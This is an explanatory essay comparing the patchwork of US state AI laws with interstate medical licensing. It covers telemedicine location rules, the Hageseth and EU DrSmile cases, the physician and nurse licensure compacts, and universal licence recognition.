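# Divergent state AI laws and regulatory arbitrage: lessons from medical licensing across state lines

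## Why medical licences and AI rules stop at state lines

In the United States, the states decide who may practise medicine. An Ohio licence alone does not give a physician the right to treat patients in Kentucky. Regulation of artificial intelligence is developing in a similar way. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and state legislatures have passed their own laws, which differ in whom they cover and what they require. States have licensed physicians separately for well over a century, while patients, physicians and now video consultations have continued to cross state lines. AI services also cross state lines, usually without anybody noticing.

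### The state's power over medicine

A licence is a state's permission to do work that is unlawful without it. A state's medical board grants physicians' licences after checking applicants' education and examination results, and can later suspend or revoke them. Each licence also has a scope of practice, the range of tasks it allows, which varies by profession and by state. For example, a nurse practitioner may prescribe drugs independently in some states but needs a physician's supervision or agreement in others. A physician's licence covers only the state of practice. Hyder and Razzak (2020), in *Telemedicine in the United States*, tell medical students that no standard licence is valid throughout the country.

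Medical licences and AI rules stop at state lines because the Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the states a general power, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall counted quarantine and health laws among the states' powers. Congress could regulate much of medical practice through its power over interstate commerce, but it has mostly left the licensing of practitioners to the states.

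The U.S. Supreme Court decided the leading case on medical licences, *Dent v. West Virginia*, in January 1889. An 1882 statute let three groups practise medicine in West Virginia: graduates of a "reputable" medical college, people who had practised in the state continuously for the ten years before March 1881, and people who passed an examination before the State Board of Health. Dent had practised in Newburg only since 1876. He held a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, but the board members for his district refused him a certificate because the board did not consider the college reputable. He did not take the examination. A jury convicted him of practising without a certificate, and the trial court fined him fifty dollars, the statutory minimum.

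Dent argued that his profession was a kind of property and that the state had taken it without the due process of law that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees. Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Court, disagreed. Field reasoned that anyone may need a physician, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that the physician has. Patients have to rely on the licence, so the state may exclude from practice those who lack one. Its conditions may be strict as long as they suit the profession and can be met through reasonable study. Field added that a state might impose new conditions on people already in practice as medical knowledge advanced. In 1903 Justice Brewer wrote for the Court that a state's power to set reasonable medical qualifications "is not open to question".

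*Dent* is a narrower decision than its reputation suggests. The Court held that a state may license physicians, but did not consider whether Congress might do so as well. West Virginia's requirements also applied only within West Virginia. Another state could accept the Cincinnati diploma, and its holder could then practise lawfully there but not in West Virginia. The statute exempted a physician "called from another State to treat a particular case" from needing a certificate, provided that the physician did not otherwise practise in West Virginia. The legislators of 1882 evidently expected physicians to cross state lines, but only occasionally.

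### When care crosses the line

Telemedicine, the delivery of care from a distance, is now routine. At NYU Langone Health in New York, telemedicine visits rose by 683 per cent between 2 March and 14 April 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic closed off ordinary appointments. Hyder and Razzak describe small rural hospitals that have no neurologist, so their emergency staff consult one by video when a stroke patient arrives. The technology allows that neurologist to be in another state.

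States can deal with such crossings through an interstate compact, a contract between states that each enacts as a statute and that binds them to common terms. Under the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, which the Federation of State Medical Boards put forward in 2014, a physician whose home board approves the application can obtain a second state's licence for a fee, with no further verification. Where no agreement exists, a court may still show comity, which is voluntary respect for another state's law or judgments. For example, an Ohio court would be showing comity if it applied Indiana's limit on malpractice damages to an Indiana hospital when no rule required it to.

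Congress can also override state law with federal law, which is called preemption. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of the House of Representatives released in June 2026, would preempt certain state laws on AI development for three years, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026).

### What the states have done about AI

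AI law distinguishes developers, which build AI systems, from deployers, which use those systems on people or offer them to people. A firm that trains a model to read X-rays is a developer, and a hospital that runs its patients' X-rays through the model is a deployer. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both. A state can put duties on either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that Colorado's 2024 act imposed a duty of care on both. Colorado has since replaced that act.

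In mid-2026, the law firm Epstein Becker Green advised businesses to plan for fifty regulatory frameworks because Congress had not acted and preemption was unlikely in the near term (*AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, was still asking for "a consistent national approach". CCIA (2026) reported that there had been AI bills in nearly every state with a legislative session that year.

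States enacted about 150 AI laws in 2025, though the exact count depends on the definition used. The usual figure, 150, comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It is based on a search of all fifty legislatures' websites and includes only enacted texts that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". By the same measure, states passed fewer than ten AI laws in 2020. Trackers with other definitions give similar totals for 2025. MultiState, a firm that follows state bills for clients, lists 145 laws out of 1,208 bills in its tracker *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and 144 laws in *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports 159, the tally of New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

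The bills of 2026 are harder to count. Goodwin gives a total of more than 1,500 without naming a source, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) repeats the number for 45 states. It probably comes from MultiState, whose tracker listed 1,561 bills in 45 states in March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. MultiState defines "AI-related" bills broadly, including measures on self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, bills that set up study committees, and budget items for AI education. In the same month, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted a little over 800 bills from 44 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). The difference is presumably due more to how each group defines an AI bill than to how thoroughly it searches.

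Most bills fail in any case. Brennen found that by 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, slightly behind the 121 of a year earlier, with some legislatures (including California's) still sitting. Many of the laws that pass place no requirements on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) counted only 26 laws from 2025 that regulated such companies directly. That count depends on what qualifies as direct regulation, and the institute was writing to rebut the White House's talk of fifty states going in fifty directions. Still, the number of new laws that bind a developer in a year is probably nearer to 26 than to 1,500.

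For a firm comparing states, the differences between them matter more than the total number of laws. California enacted 20 of the AI laws that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, Texas 12 and New York 10, while Missouri and Rhode Island had enacted none by the end of that year. The laws also differ in aim. Montana protects a right to own and use computing resources, including AI tools, and allows the government to restrict it only on narrow grounds. California, New York and Illinois have instead passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

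State bills on AI and health rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026).

### Practitioners and software

In both telemedicine and AI services, a distant provider serves someone who is badly placed to judge the service and whose own state wants to protect them. Field's argument about physicians applies at least as well to a chatbot that gives medical advice, since the user sees fluent answers and cannot inspect what produced them. Patients have had trouble even when humans provided the service. Hyder and Razzak describe a study by Resneck and colleagues in which medical residents posed as patients and sent photographs to websites and apps that treat skin disease. Some of the services assigned them a physician abroad who had no licence in their state, and the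 diagnoses went wrong in conditions, such as secondary syphilis, where the physician needed a fuller history. A few legislatures already protect licensed work from AI. Goodwin reports that Illinois forbids AI to replace licensed therapists in delivering care, and that California forbids AI systems to claim falsely that they hold a health-care licence.

The comparison between medical licensing and AI regulation fails in three ways, the most obvious of which is scale. A physician has limited hours and must decide to enter a new state, apply for a licence and pay a fee. Telemedicine lets clinicians care for many more patients (in one home-monitoring programme for heart failure, three or four nurses looked after 250 patients), but their hours are still limited. A chatbot on the open web is available in all fifty states on the day it is released, and its developer has to take some step to keep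 it out of any of them.

This makes the patchwork a greater burden for developers than for physicians. Engine points out that a startup with customers in twelve states may have to follow twelve sets of rules, and Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between states critical to reducing the burden. Scale also gives developers more to gain from following only a lenient state's rules. If those rules applied wherever they worked, a physician would gain a larger practice, while a developer would gain a national market.

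Software also changes all at once. A physician who moves to a second state is the same person the first state's board examined, and although skill fades or improves, it does so slowly and in one physician at a time. A developer can update a model overnight and change how every copy under its control behaves, including in states that were satisfied with the old behaviour. A second state that had relied on the first state's review would then be relying on a review of a version nobody runs any more. Field's remark that new knowledge may call for new conditions was about a profession that changed over years. Fast updates also have an advantage, since a correction reaches every user of the updated service at once, while a profession can take a long time to abandon a bad practice.

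Another difference is that an AI licence would be held by a company rather than a trained person. Dent could have sat an examination, but a corporation cannot, so a state that wants assurance has to look at the product's test results and the firm's procedures. A company's home state is also harder to identify than a physician's. A company can incorporate in one state, employ its engineers in another, rent computers in a third and leave deployment to a separate firm in a fourth. Which of these counts as home depends partly on the law and partly on the company's own choices.

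For most AI services, the comparison with a licence holder is only an analogy. The state laws in Goodwin's survey mainly impose duties on whoever builds or offers a system: to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, to maintain a safety protocol, to let people contest an automated decision. A developer can owe all of these duties without asking any state's permission to begin. Medicine's lessons about recognising another state's licence therefore apply most directly where a state does grant permission, and more loosely elsewhere.

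People talk of regulatory arbitrage because companies can choose where to locate. The term means arranging where or how to carry on an activity so that a lighter rule applies, while the activity stays substantially the same. Suppose a telemedicine company moves its physicians' desks from a strict state to a lenient one and continues treating the same patients by video. The move succeeds if the governing rule depends on where the physician sits, but it is a wasted expense if the rule depends on where the patient is. A developer that reincorporates in a state with no AI laws takes the same risk. Differences between states' rules therefore do not by themselves let a provider escape the stricter one, and the question for both physicians and developers is when they do.

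## Where remote care takes place in law: the patient's location or the provider's

When a patient in one state talks by video to a physician in another, both states have some claim to regulate the conversation. A location rule determines where the care legally takes place, and therefore which licence the physician needs. A patient-location rule puts the care where the patient is at the time of the visit, and a provider-location rule puts it where the provider is. American states generally use the patient's location, while the European Union uses the provider's.

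### The American rule and *Hageseth*

Clinicians who see patients by telehealth typically need a licence in the state where the patient is, as Shah, Mehrotra and Bressman (2025) explain in *Prevalence of interstate telehealth comparing internet protocol and home address*. The patient's location during the visit counts, even if the patient lives elsewhere. Ivanova, Cummins and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine*, describe a physician with a New York licence whose patient attends college in California or spends part of the year in Florida. The physician may see that patient only while the patient is in New York, regardless of where the physician is during the call.

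A state can enforce this rule against a physician who has never entered it, as the California Court of Appeal held in *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007). In June 2005 John McKay, of San Mateo County, California, ordered fluoxetine (generic Prozac) from a website based outside the United States. In an online questionnaire, he gave a California address, reported moderate depression and denied being suicidal. The site's operators sent the questionnaire to JRB Health Solutions, a company with headquarters in Florida and a server in Texas, which forwarded it to Christian Hageseth, a psychiatrist in Fort Collins, Colorado. Hageseth wrote a prescription online and returned it to the Texas server. A pharmacy in Mississippi filled it and mailed the drug to McKay. Several weeks later McKay died by suicide, with alcohol and a detectable amount of fluoxetine in his blood.

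Hageseth was licensed in Colorado but not in California. In May 2006 the San Mateo district attorney charged him with the felony of practising medicine in California without a licence, and the trial court set bail at $500,000. Hageseth asked the Court of Appeal to stop the case. He had been in Colorado throughout, had no agent in California and had communicated only with JRB. He argued that his practice of medicine "began and ended" when he wrote the prescription in Colorado, and that filling it in Mississippi was a separate act under a separate licence.

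Presiding Justice Kline, writing for a unanimous panel, rejected the argument. California's Penal Code covers offences begun outside the state and completed inside it. Kline connected this provision with a 1911 opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who held that a state may punish acts committed elsewhere but "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it". An older Georgia case illustrates the idea. If a man in South Carolina fires a shot into Georgia, the law regards him as having travelled with the bullet.

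The detrimental effect in *Hageseth* was the unlicensed treatment of a patient in California, not McKay's death, because a conviction for unlicensed practice does not require proof of injury. The statute protects Californians from treatment by people who may lack the training and who have not submitted to California's regulation, and that harm occurs where the patient is. Hageseth knew from the questionnaire that McKay lived in California and that the drug would go there. Kline therefore placed the completed offence in California and treated the intermediaries in other states as irrelevant.

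The court decided only jurisdiction, for which the facts had to be more likely than not. The prosecution would still have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt at trial. Hageseth's lawyer later told American Medical News (2009) that the court's theory required proof of intent to harm, and that a federal court had found that the drug played no role in the death and had dismissed a civil action by McKay's parents. Neither point undermines California's jurisdiction, which Kline based on the unlicensed treatment rather than the death.

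Hageseth's stronger argument was that prosecuting him would not deter other online prescribers, and Kline conceded that this claim "cannot be so easily dismissed". Such physicians, or the websites that employ them, usually conceal their names, locations and licences, and regulators spend a lot of time and money finding them. A state also cannot hold a criminal trial without the defendant. Some states now have shield laws, which protect their practitioners from other states' legal action over care that is lawful at home. California's separate civil statute on internet prescribing was also weak against non-residents at the time. Residents who broke it faced a penalty of up to $25,000 for each occurrence, but the statute provided only for reporting non-residents to their home licensing authority. Even when the law of the patient's state governs, that state may need the provider's state to act.

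### Exceptions, and the drive across the line

Without exceptions, the patient-location rule would forbid much useful care. The oldest exception covers consultations between physicians, which West Virginia's 1882 statute already allowed. California exempts an out-of-state practitioner who consults with a California licensee, as the Court of Appeal noted. That practitioner may not appoint a place to meet patients in California, take calls from patients there, give orders, or have ultimate authority over the care or the primary diagnosis. A neurologist in Nevada may therefore advise a California emergency physician about a stroke patient by video if the emergency physician makes the decisions, but would need a California licence to order the treatment.

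Travelling patients are harder to deal with. Kline expressly left aside the common case in which a Californian sees a physician while visiting another state and comes home with a prescription. The patient went to the physician, so the care took place in the other state on any view. The location is less clear when a patient calls their usual physician for a follow-up while away. Exemptions for occasional work can help. Under section 12-240-107 of the *Colorado Revised Statutes*, a physician who practises lawfully in another state may, on certain conditions, occasionally provide services in Colorado without a Colorado licence. A Kansas physician could plausibly rely on this for one follow-up call with a patient on a skiing holiday, but probably not for weekly calls through the winter.

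States can also keep the patient-location rule but require less of out-of-state physicians who provide only remote care, by offering them a special licence or registration. The Federation of State Medical Boards drafted model legislation for a special-purpose licence to practise across state lines "by electronic or other means", and Alabama, Tennessee and Texas were among the states that had adopted it by 2007. California's legislature authorised its board to develop a registration programme for out-of-state physicians. The same section of the law states that a physician outside California who treats a person in California by any medium is practising in California.

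Where no exception applies, some patients drive to the nearest spot in the provider's state, park, and take the video call in the car, which Ivanova and colleagues describe as the "telemedicine parking lot". A New Jersey patient whose physician is licensed only in New York would have to drive into New York for the call, even though the advice would be the same in either state. Ivanova and colleagues give no figure for how often patients do this, and several of them work for Doxy.me, a telemedicine company that would benefit from simpler licensing.

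### Finding out where the patient is

A physician who must be licensed where the patient is needs to know the patient's location, and usually relies on the home address in the patient's record. Earlier researchers used home addresses to estimate that about 5 per cent of telehealth visits crossed a state line, but a home address does not show whether a patient is travelling.

Shah and colleagues instead located patients by internet address. They linked all adult primary care telehealth visits at their academic health system in Pennsylvania between May 2020 and September 2021 to data from the video platform, BlueJeans. The platform recorded each patient's internet address and the associated city, state and country. A visit counted as out of state if the patient and the provider's practice site were in different states. States had relaxed their licensing rules because of the pandemic, so the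 data show where patients called from when those rules did not stop them.

The sample contained 150,343 visits by 94,109 patients. Of these visits, 10.1 per cent were out of state based on the patient's home address and 19.2 per cent based on internet address. The two addresses indicated different states in 12.0 per cent of visits.

The mismatch that matters most for licensing is a record that places the patient in the provider's state when the patient is somewhere else, because the provider then sees no reason to check for another licence. If the internet addresses were right, the gap between 19.2 and 10.1 per cent means that this happened in at least 9.1 per cent of visits, or about 13,700. Mismatches were concentrated among patients who joined from more than one state. These patients made up 19.5 per cent of the 32,061 with more than one visit, and the recorded state was wrong in 44.5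 per cent of their visits.

The one-in-five figure is not a reliable national estimate. The health system sits where three states meet, so its patients cross state lines more easily than patients in the middle of Texas do, and the pandemic made travel patterns unusual. Internet addresses can also give the wrong location. A virtual private network, which routes a connection through another place, can make a patient in Philadelphia appear to be in New Jersey. An out-of-state visit is not necessarily unlicensed, since a Philadelphia physician may also have a New Jersey licence. The 12 per cent figure is still strong evidence that a home address is a poor way to establish a patient's location.

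Providers are supposed to verify the patient's location at each visit, but Shah and colleagues report that this requirement is rarely enforced. The simplest check is to ask, but a patient who knows that the provider can treat people in New York and not in New Jersey has a reason to lie. Location can also be checked automatically. Kline observed in 2007 that websites could already filter content by the user's location, and cited a Kansas court order that barred an online prescriber from supplying prescription drugs to people in Kansas unless it had a Kansas licence. The order also required the prescriber's advertisements to state that it would not deliver there. A company that offers a chatbot under different state laws also has to determine where its users are, but it has far more of them and may know little beyond their IP addresses.

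### The European rule

Under a provider-location rule, none of this checking is necessary for licensing purposes. The European Union adopted such a rule for telemedicine in *Directive 2011/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), on patients' rights in cross-border healthcare. Under the directive, healthcare normally takes place in the member state where the patient receives it, but telemedicine legally takes place in the member state where the provider is established. The directive also requires cross-border care to comply with the legislation and the quality and safety standards of the state where it takes place, which for telemedicine is the provider's state.

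For years it was unclear whether the directive's telemedicine provision applied only to reimbursement, since much of the directive is about who reimburses the cost of treatment abroad. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question on 11 September 2025 in *Case C-115/24* (2025), a dispute over teeth-straightening.

A German company, Urban Technology, advertised transparent aligners under the brand DrSmile. Customers in Austria used its website to book an appointment with a local partner dentist. The dentist took a history, made a 3D scan of the jaw, did any preparatory work, and sent the images and a recommendation to DZK Deutsche Zahnklinik, another German company. DZK made the treatment contract with the patient, supplied the aligners, and monitored progress using photographs of their teeth that patients sent through an app. DZK had a German licence to run a dental clinic,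 but its owners were not dentists. Austrian law required every member of a dental practice company to be a dentist, and required dentists to practise personally and directly.

The Austrian Dental Chamber sued UJ, one of the partner dentists, for taking part in dentistry by foreign companies that lacked Austrian authorisation. A court in Klagenfurt refused an interim injunction, but an appeal court in Graz largely granted it. The Austrian Supreme Court then referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice, suggesting that protecting patients might require a provider to follow the professional rules of the patient's home state.

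The Court of Justice held that the telemedicine provision applies to everything the directive regulates, not just reimbursement, so telemedicine must comply with the law of the state where the provider is established. The court also based this on the EU's directive on electronic commerce, which subjects online service providers to their home state's rules, including those on qualifications and authorisations. The directive on professional qualifications, which can subject a visiting practitioner to the host state's professional rules, did not apply because only the service had crossed the border.

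The judges also kept the exception narrow by limiting telemedicine to care that a provider in another member state gives at a distance, exclusively through information and communication technology. Care given with patient and provider in the same room is not telemedicine, even if much of the wider treatment happens online. The court therefore applied German law to DZK's remote work and Austrian law to what UJ did in person, regardless of which part of the DrSmile treatment was larger. DZK also could not use its contract with UJ to present the scan as its own German service, an approach the judges considered artificial.

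Later that year Vienna's medical chamber, the Ärztekammer für Wien, explained in *EuGH C-115/24* (2025) that doctors entitled to practise in their home state need not also meet the professional rules of the patient's state for purely remote work. Austrian case law is still developing. In March 2026 the Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, 2026) applied the judgment to a similar aligner arrangement and classed the therapy as a complex medical treatment, the kind that the Court of Justice had divided into parts.

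The patient's state keeps some control under the European rule, because it can apply the same reimbursement conditions to telemedicine from abroad as to care at home. The directive also requires the provider's state to ensure that patients have a complaints procedure and that providers carry liability insurance or something equivalent. That state must not discriminate against patients from other member states on grounds of nationality. These duties make it easier for Austria to accept German regulation of care for Austrians. An American state that switched to a provider-location rule on its own would have no such assurance about the other forty-nine.

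### One consultation under both rules

Suppose one state, Strict, lets physicians prescribe sleeping pills only after an in-person examination, while its neighbour, Lenient, accepts a video call. Each state requires its own licence for care that takes place there. A physician who practises in Strict wants to prescribe by video to a patient at home in Strict, and considers moving the practice to Lenient to do so.

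| Patient is in | Provider is established in | Licensing law under a patient-location rule | Licensing law under a provider-location rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Strict | Lenient | Strict | Lenient |
| Lenient | Strict | Lenient | Strict |
| Lenient | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |

Under the patient-location rule, the physician still needs Strict's licence after the move and must still examine the patient in person, because the patient is still in Strict. A physician who gave up that licence and kept prescribing would be in Hageseth's position. Under the provider-location rule, Lenient's law governs the same video call as soon as the practice is established there, and Strict can no longer require its licence or its examination. The patient, who has not moved, may not notice that the law has changed.

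If the patient instead drives to Lenient for the call, the governing law changes only under the patient-location rule, which is why some American patients cross a state line and take telemedicine calls from parking lots. Each rule therefore allows someone to choose the law by moving, but a patient's drive changes the law for one visit, while a provider's move changes it for every patient the provider treats remotely. This makes regulatory arbitrage by providers a much bigger concern under the European rule.

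In practice, both rules are somewhat less simple than the table shows. An American state may also object to what a physician does from its territory. California courts have upheld jurisdiction over unlicensed practice that began in California and finished elsewhere. A physician in Strict who treats patients in Lenient might therefore have to satisfy both states. Moving to Lenient could end Strict's jurisdiction over the physician, but not the jurisdiction of any state where the patients are. In Europe, a physician does not become established in Lenient by working there for an afternoon. If the treatment also needs a blood test in Strict, Strict's law governs the test.

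## How compacts and reciprocity recognise an out-of-state licence

American states treat remote care as taking place where the patient is, so a physician who sees patients by video in four states needs four licences. States have made those licences easier to get without changing that rule. Most have joined a compact that offers physicians an expedited licence, which is a full, separate licence that a second state issues quickly by relying on the first state's checks. Most have also joined a nursing compact, under which a nurse's home state issues a multistate licence that allows practice in every member state. Roughly half of the states have some form of universal licensing recognition, under which a state accepts licences from any other state without requiring anything in return.

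### A physician with four licences

Suppose an internist who lives and works in Madison, Wisconsin, wants to treat patients by video in Iowa, Minnesota and Illinois. All four states belong to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact. Without the compact, the internist would apply to three more boards, and each would check the same diploma and examination results.

Under the compact, the internist first designates a state of principal licence, whose board will do the checking. The compact, which the Michigan Senate's *Senate Bill No. 303* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the physician to have a full, unrestricted licence in that state and to live there, do at least a quarter of their practice there, or have an employer there. A physician with none of these links to a member state may designate their state of residence for federal income tax. These conditions make it hard to pick a board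 merely because it is quick or lax, although a physician who lives in one member state and works in another can choose between the two.

The internist then applies to Wisconsin's board and pays $700, of which the board keeps $300. The other $400 goes to the Interstate Medical Licensure Compact Commission (IMLCC), the joint agency that runs the compact. Wisconsin's board checks nine requirements. The applicant must have:

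- graduated from an accredited or internationally listed medical school
- passed each part of the national licensing examination within three attempts
- completed accredited postgraduate training
- obtained certification in a specialty
- a full licence from a member board
- no criminal record for a felony or other serious offence
- no history of professional discipline
- no suspension or revocation of a permit to prescribe controlled drugs
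- no active investigation by a licensing agency or the police.

Several of the compact's eligibility requirements are stricter than a state's ordinary rules. According to the Medical Board of California's *Interstate Compact* (2015), for example, California required one year of postgraduate training for graduates of American schools, allowed four attempts at the last part of the examination, and judged each conviction individually. A physician who does not meet the compact's standard can still apply to each state in the ordinary way. IMLCC (2025) found that 7 per cent of the applications in its yearly sample failed the eligibility check, down from 16 per cent in 2020.

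If the internist qualifies, Wisconsin's board issues a letter of qualification. The internist then selects Iowa, Minnesota and Illinois and pays each state's normal licence fee. Those boards are not allowed to verify "static qualifications", such as education and examination results, again.

Once a board has the letter and the fee, it must issue the licence. In August 2026 the commission answered written questions from the Medical Board of California, which was considering whether to support joining the compact. According to IMLCC's *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (2026), California would have to license a qualified physician even if it had previously refused that person, and could not require its own fingerprint clearance first.

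The internist now has four full licences. The Iowa licence is the same as one an Iowa physician obtains directly, and it comes with Iowa's practice rules, continuing-education requirements and renewal fees. The commission charges another $100 each time a physician requests licences in more states, and $25 for each renewal.

Member states currently pay nothing. The compact allows the commission to charge them an annual assessment, but it has never done so and has ruled it out through fiscal 2028, according to IMLCC's *FY2025 Annual Report*. Boards can earn money from the compact. By December 2025, Arizona's medical board had received $839,750 from compact applications in fiscal 2026.

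The commission's latest processing times are in its presentation to California's osteopathic board, also entitled *The Expedited Pathway To Medical Licensure* (IMLCC, 2026). On average, a physician waits 38 days for the letter of qualification and 22 more for all the requested licences, or about two months altogether. Slow cases raise the second average a good deal, since 47 per cent of physicians receive all their licences within a week of the letter. The first stage took 52 days in 2022. *IMLC's impact on NC* (NCMB, 2026) reports that in North Carolina, which began taking part in January 2026, nearly 1,400 physicians applied through the compact in five months and received licences in under ten days on average. The state's medical board probably counted from the arrival of the letter.

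Membership and use have both grown quickly. In the fiscal 2025 report, the members were 42 states, the District of Columbia and Guam, and they had issued more than 170,000 licences through the compact since 2017. By August 2026, 44 states were members, and more than 65,000 physicians had obtained over 220,000 licences. Four of the 46 member jurisdictions were still preparing to take part. New Mexico, a new member, expected to start in December 2026 or January 2027, according to the New Mexico Medical Board's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact (IMLC) Update*. Physicians obtain four licences each on average, but 62 per cent obtain only one or two, and 14 per cent obtain seven or more.

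### When one board disciplines the physician

The internist's four licences are separate, but discipline against one affects the others. The effect depends on which board acts and how severely.

If Wisconsin, the state of principal licence, suspends or revokes the internist's licence, or the internist surrenders it to avoid discipline, the other three licences automatically take the same status. If Wisconsin later restores its licence, the internist still cannot practise normally in Iowa, Minnesota or Illinois until that state's board restores its own.

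If Iowa suspends or revokes its licence instead, the compact automatically suspends the other three for ninety days while those boards investigate, though each board may end its suspension early. A reprimand in Iowa does not automatically suspend the other licences, but the other boards may treat Iowa's findings as conclusive and impose the same sanction or a lighter one. They may also open their own cases.

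Even a reprimand can end the internist's use of the compact, because a physician must have no disciplinary record to renew a compact licence. A reprimand counts if the board must report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal record of actions against clinicians. IMLCC promises to notify member boards within 48 hours of learning of disciplinary action. Boards can also investigate jointly, and a subpoena from one member state is enforceable in the others.

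A state leaves the compact by repealing the statute that enacted it. The withdrawal takes effect once a year has passed since the repeal and the state has notified the governor of every other member. If a member fails to meet its obligations, the commission can sue it in federal court or, as a last resort, expel it by majority vote. In August 2025 the commissioners met to consider whether Maryland was in default but postponed the question to November. Maryland was still on the commission's list of full participants a year later.

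### A nurse with one licence

The Nurse Licensure Compact requires fewer steps. A nurse who lives in Camden, New Jersey, might telephone patients who live in Pennsylvania and Delaware after they leave hospital. All three states belong to the compact, so the nurse applies to New Jersey for a multistate licence and pays its fee. Pennsylvania and Delaware require neither an application nor a fee. If a patient lives in New York, the nurse needs a separate New York licence, because New York has not joined.

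A nurse must apply for a multistate licence in their state of primary residence, usually the one on their driving licence or tax return. They cannot choose their employer's state instead, as a physician can. Under a rule that took effect in January 2024, a nurse who moves from New Jersey to Pennsylvania has sixty days to apply there. Oklahoma's state government explains the rule in *Multistate Nurse Licensure Compact*. If the nurse moved to New York instead, the multistate licence would become an ordinary licence valid only in New Jersey.

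This arrangement requires considerable trust between states, and the first version of the compact did not provide enough basis for it. Eight states put that version into effect in 2000, but adoption slowed because the text did not require criminal background checks. The compact's sponsors rewrote it in 2013 and 2014, according to the *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report* from ICNLCA, the commission that now runs the compact. The new version became law in July 2017, when North Carolina became the 26th state to enact it, and began operating on 19 January 2018.

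The rewritten compact sets uniform requirements for a multistate licence. An applicant must have graduated from an approved nursing programme or a foreign equivalent, passed the national nursing examination, and undergone fingerprint checks against state and federal criminal records. Any felony conviction disqualifies the applicant, while boards consider misdemeanours related to nursing case by case. The applicant must also meet the home state's licensing requirements. A nurse who meets only the home state's requirements can still obtain a licence for that state alone.

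When the Camden nurse calls a patient in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania's nursing law governs the call, even though New Jersey issued the multistate licence. Pennsylvania can also withdraw the nurse's right to practise there, but only New Jersey can revoke the licence. New Jersey must treat misconduct in Pennsylvania as seriously as if it had happened at home, but it applies its own law in deciding what to do. If it restricts the multistate licence, the nurse may not practise in any other member state until New Jersey has lifted all the restrictions.

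This works only if boards know what other boards have done, so member states report each nurse's licensing and disciplinary history to a shared database, as Maine's version of the compact (available from FindLaw) requires. The database does not fully replace an application. Iowa's medical board knows that the Madison internist has an Iowa licence because it issued it, but Pennsylvania's nursing board may not learn that the Camden nurse has been treating Pennsylvanians until somebody complains.

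The nurse compact had 43 member jurisdictions in fiscal 2025, including Massachusetts, which enacted it in November 2024. Nine states and the District of Columbia were still not members in March 2026, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Nurse Licensure Compact*. Guam, a partial member, let nurses with multistate licences practise there but could not yet issue such licences to its own residents. A state leaves by repealing its compact statute, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later.

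### A physician who moves to Arizona

Some practitioners do not qualify under either compact. Suppose a Milwaukee physician who never obtained specialty certification moves to Phoenix. Wisconsin did not require certification for an ordinary licence, but the medical compact does, so the physician cannot get a letter of qualification. Arizona's 2019 universal recognition law, a model for other states, offers another route to a licence.

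Arizona requires an out-of-state physician to have been licensed in another state for at least a year, at the same level of practice, and to be in good standing wherever licensed. The physician must have met the other state's education and examination requirements and have no disqualifying criminal history. If another board has disciplined the physician, Arizona's board decides whether the problem has been resolved. The board can also require an examination on Arizona law. Arizona does not require the other state's licensing requirements to match its own, or the other state to accept Arizona physicians in return.

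The physician receives an Arizona licence that is valid only in Arizona. The physician has to follow Arizona's practice rules, and Arizona's board can suspend or revoke the licence. Unlike the medical compact, the recognition law does not automatically suspend a physician's licence when another state suspends theirs. Boards instead rely on the National Practitioner Data Bank and their own inquiries to learn about problems elsewhere.

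Arizona's law applies only to people who establish residence in the state, which limits its use for telemedicine. It would not help the Milwaukee physician treat Phoenix patients by video from Wisconsin. Arizona has since created a separate registration for out-of-state telehealth providers. A residency condition suits a state that mainly wants to attract workers, and it reassures local practitioners that recognition will not bring in competitors who live elsewhere. Other states, including Pennsylvania, recognise licences without requiring residence.

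Under a law also passed in 2019, Pennsylvania's boards instead accept an out-of-state licence if the issuing state's requirements are substantially equivalent to Pennsylvania's or stricter. Applicants must also demonstrate competence, for instance through recent practice. Suppose Pennsylvania requires two years of supervised training for a profession and another state requires one. A practitioner from that state could fail the equivalence test even after ten years of good work, while Arizona would look mainly at the practitioner's record.

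Arizona's test depends on the standards of whichever state first licensed the practitioner, and those may be low. Pennsylvania's test protects the state's own standard but lets its boards treat small differences as important, so applicants cannot predict the result. Boards also have trouble when the same title means different things in different states. A nurse practitioner from a state that requires a physician's supervision may not be at the "same practice level" as one who prescribes independently in Arizona.

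### How the devices compare

| | Medical compact | Nurse compact | Universal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the practitioner gets | A separate licence from each state chosen | One licence for all member states | A licence from the recognising state |
| Who sets the entry standard | The compact, through nine requirements | The compact and the home state | The first state, subject to the recognising state's conditions |
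| Whose practice rules bind | Those of the patient's state | Those of the patient's state | Those of the recognising state, for patients there |
| Who can discipline | Each state that issued a licence, with automatic effects on the others | The home state can act against the licence; any member can end practice within its borders | The recognising state, for its own licence |
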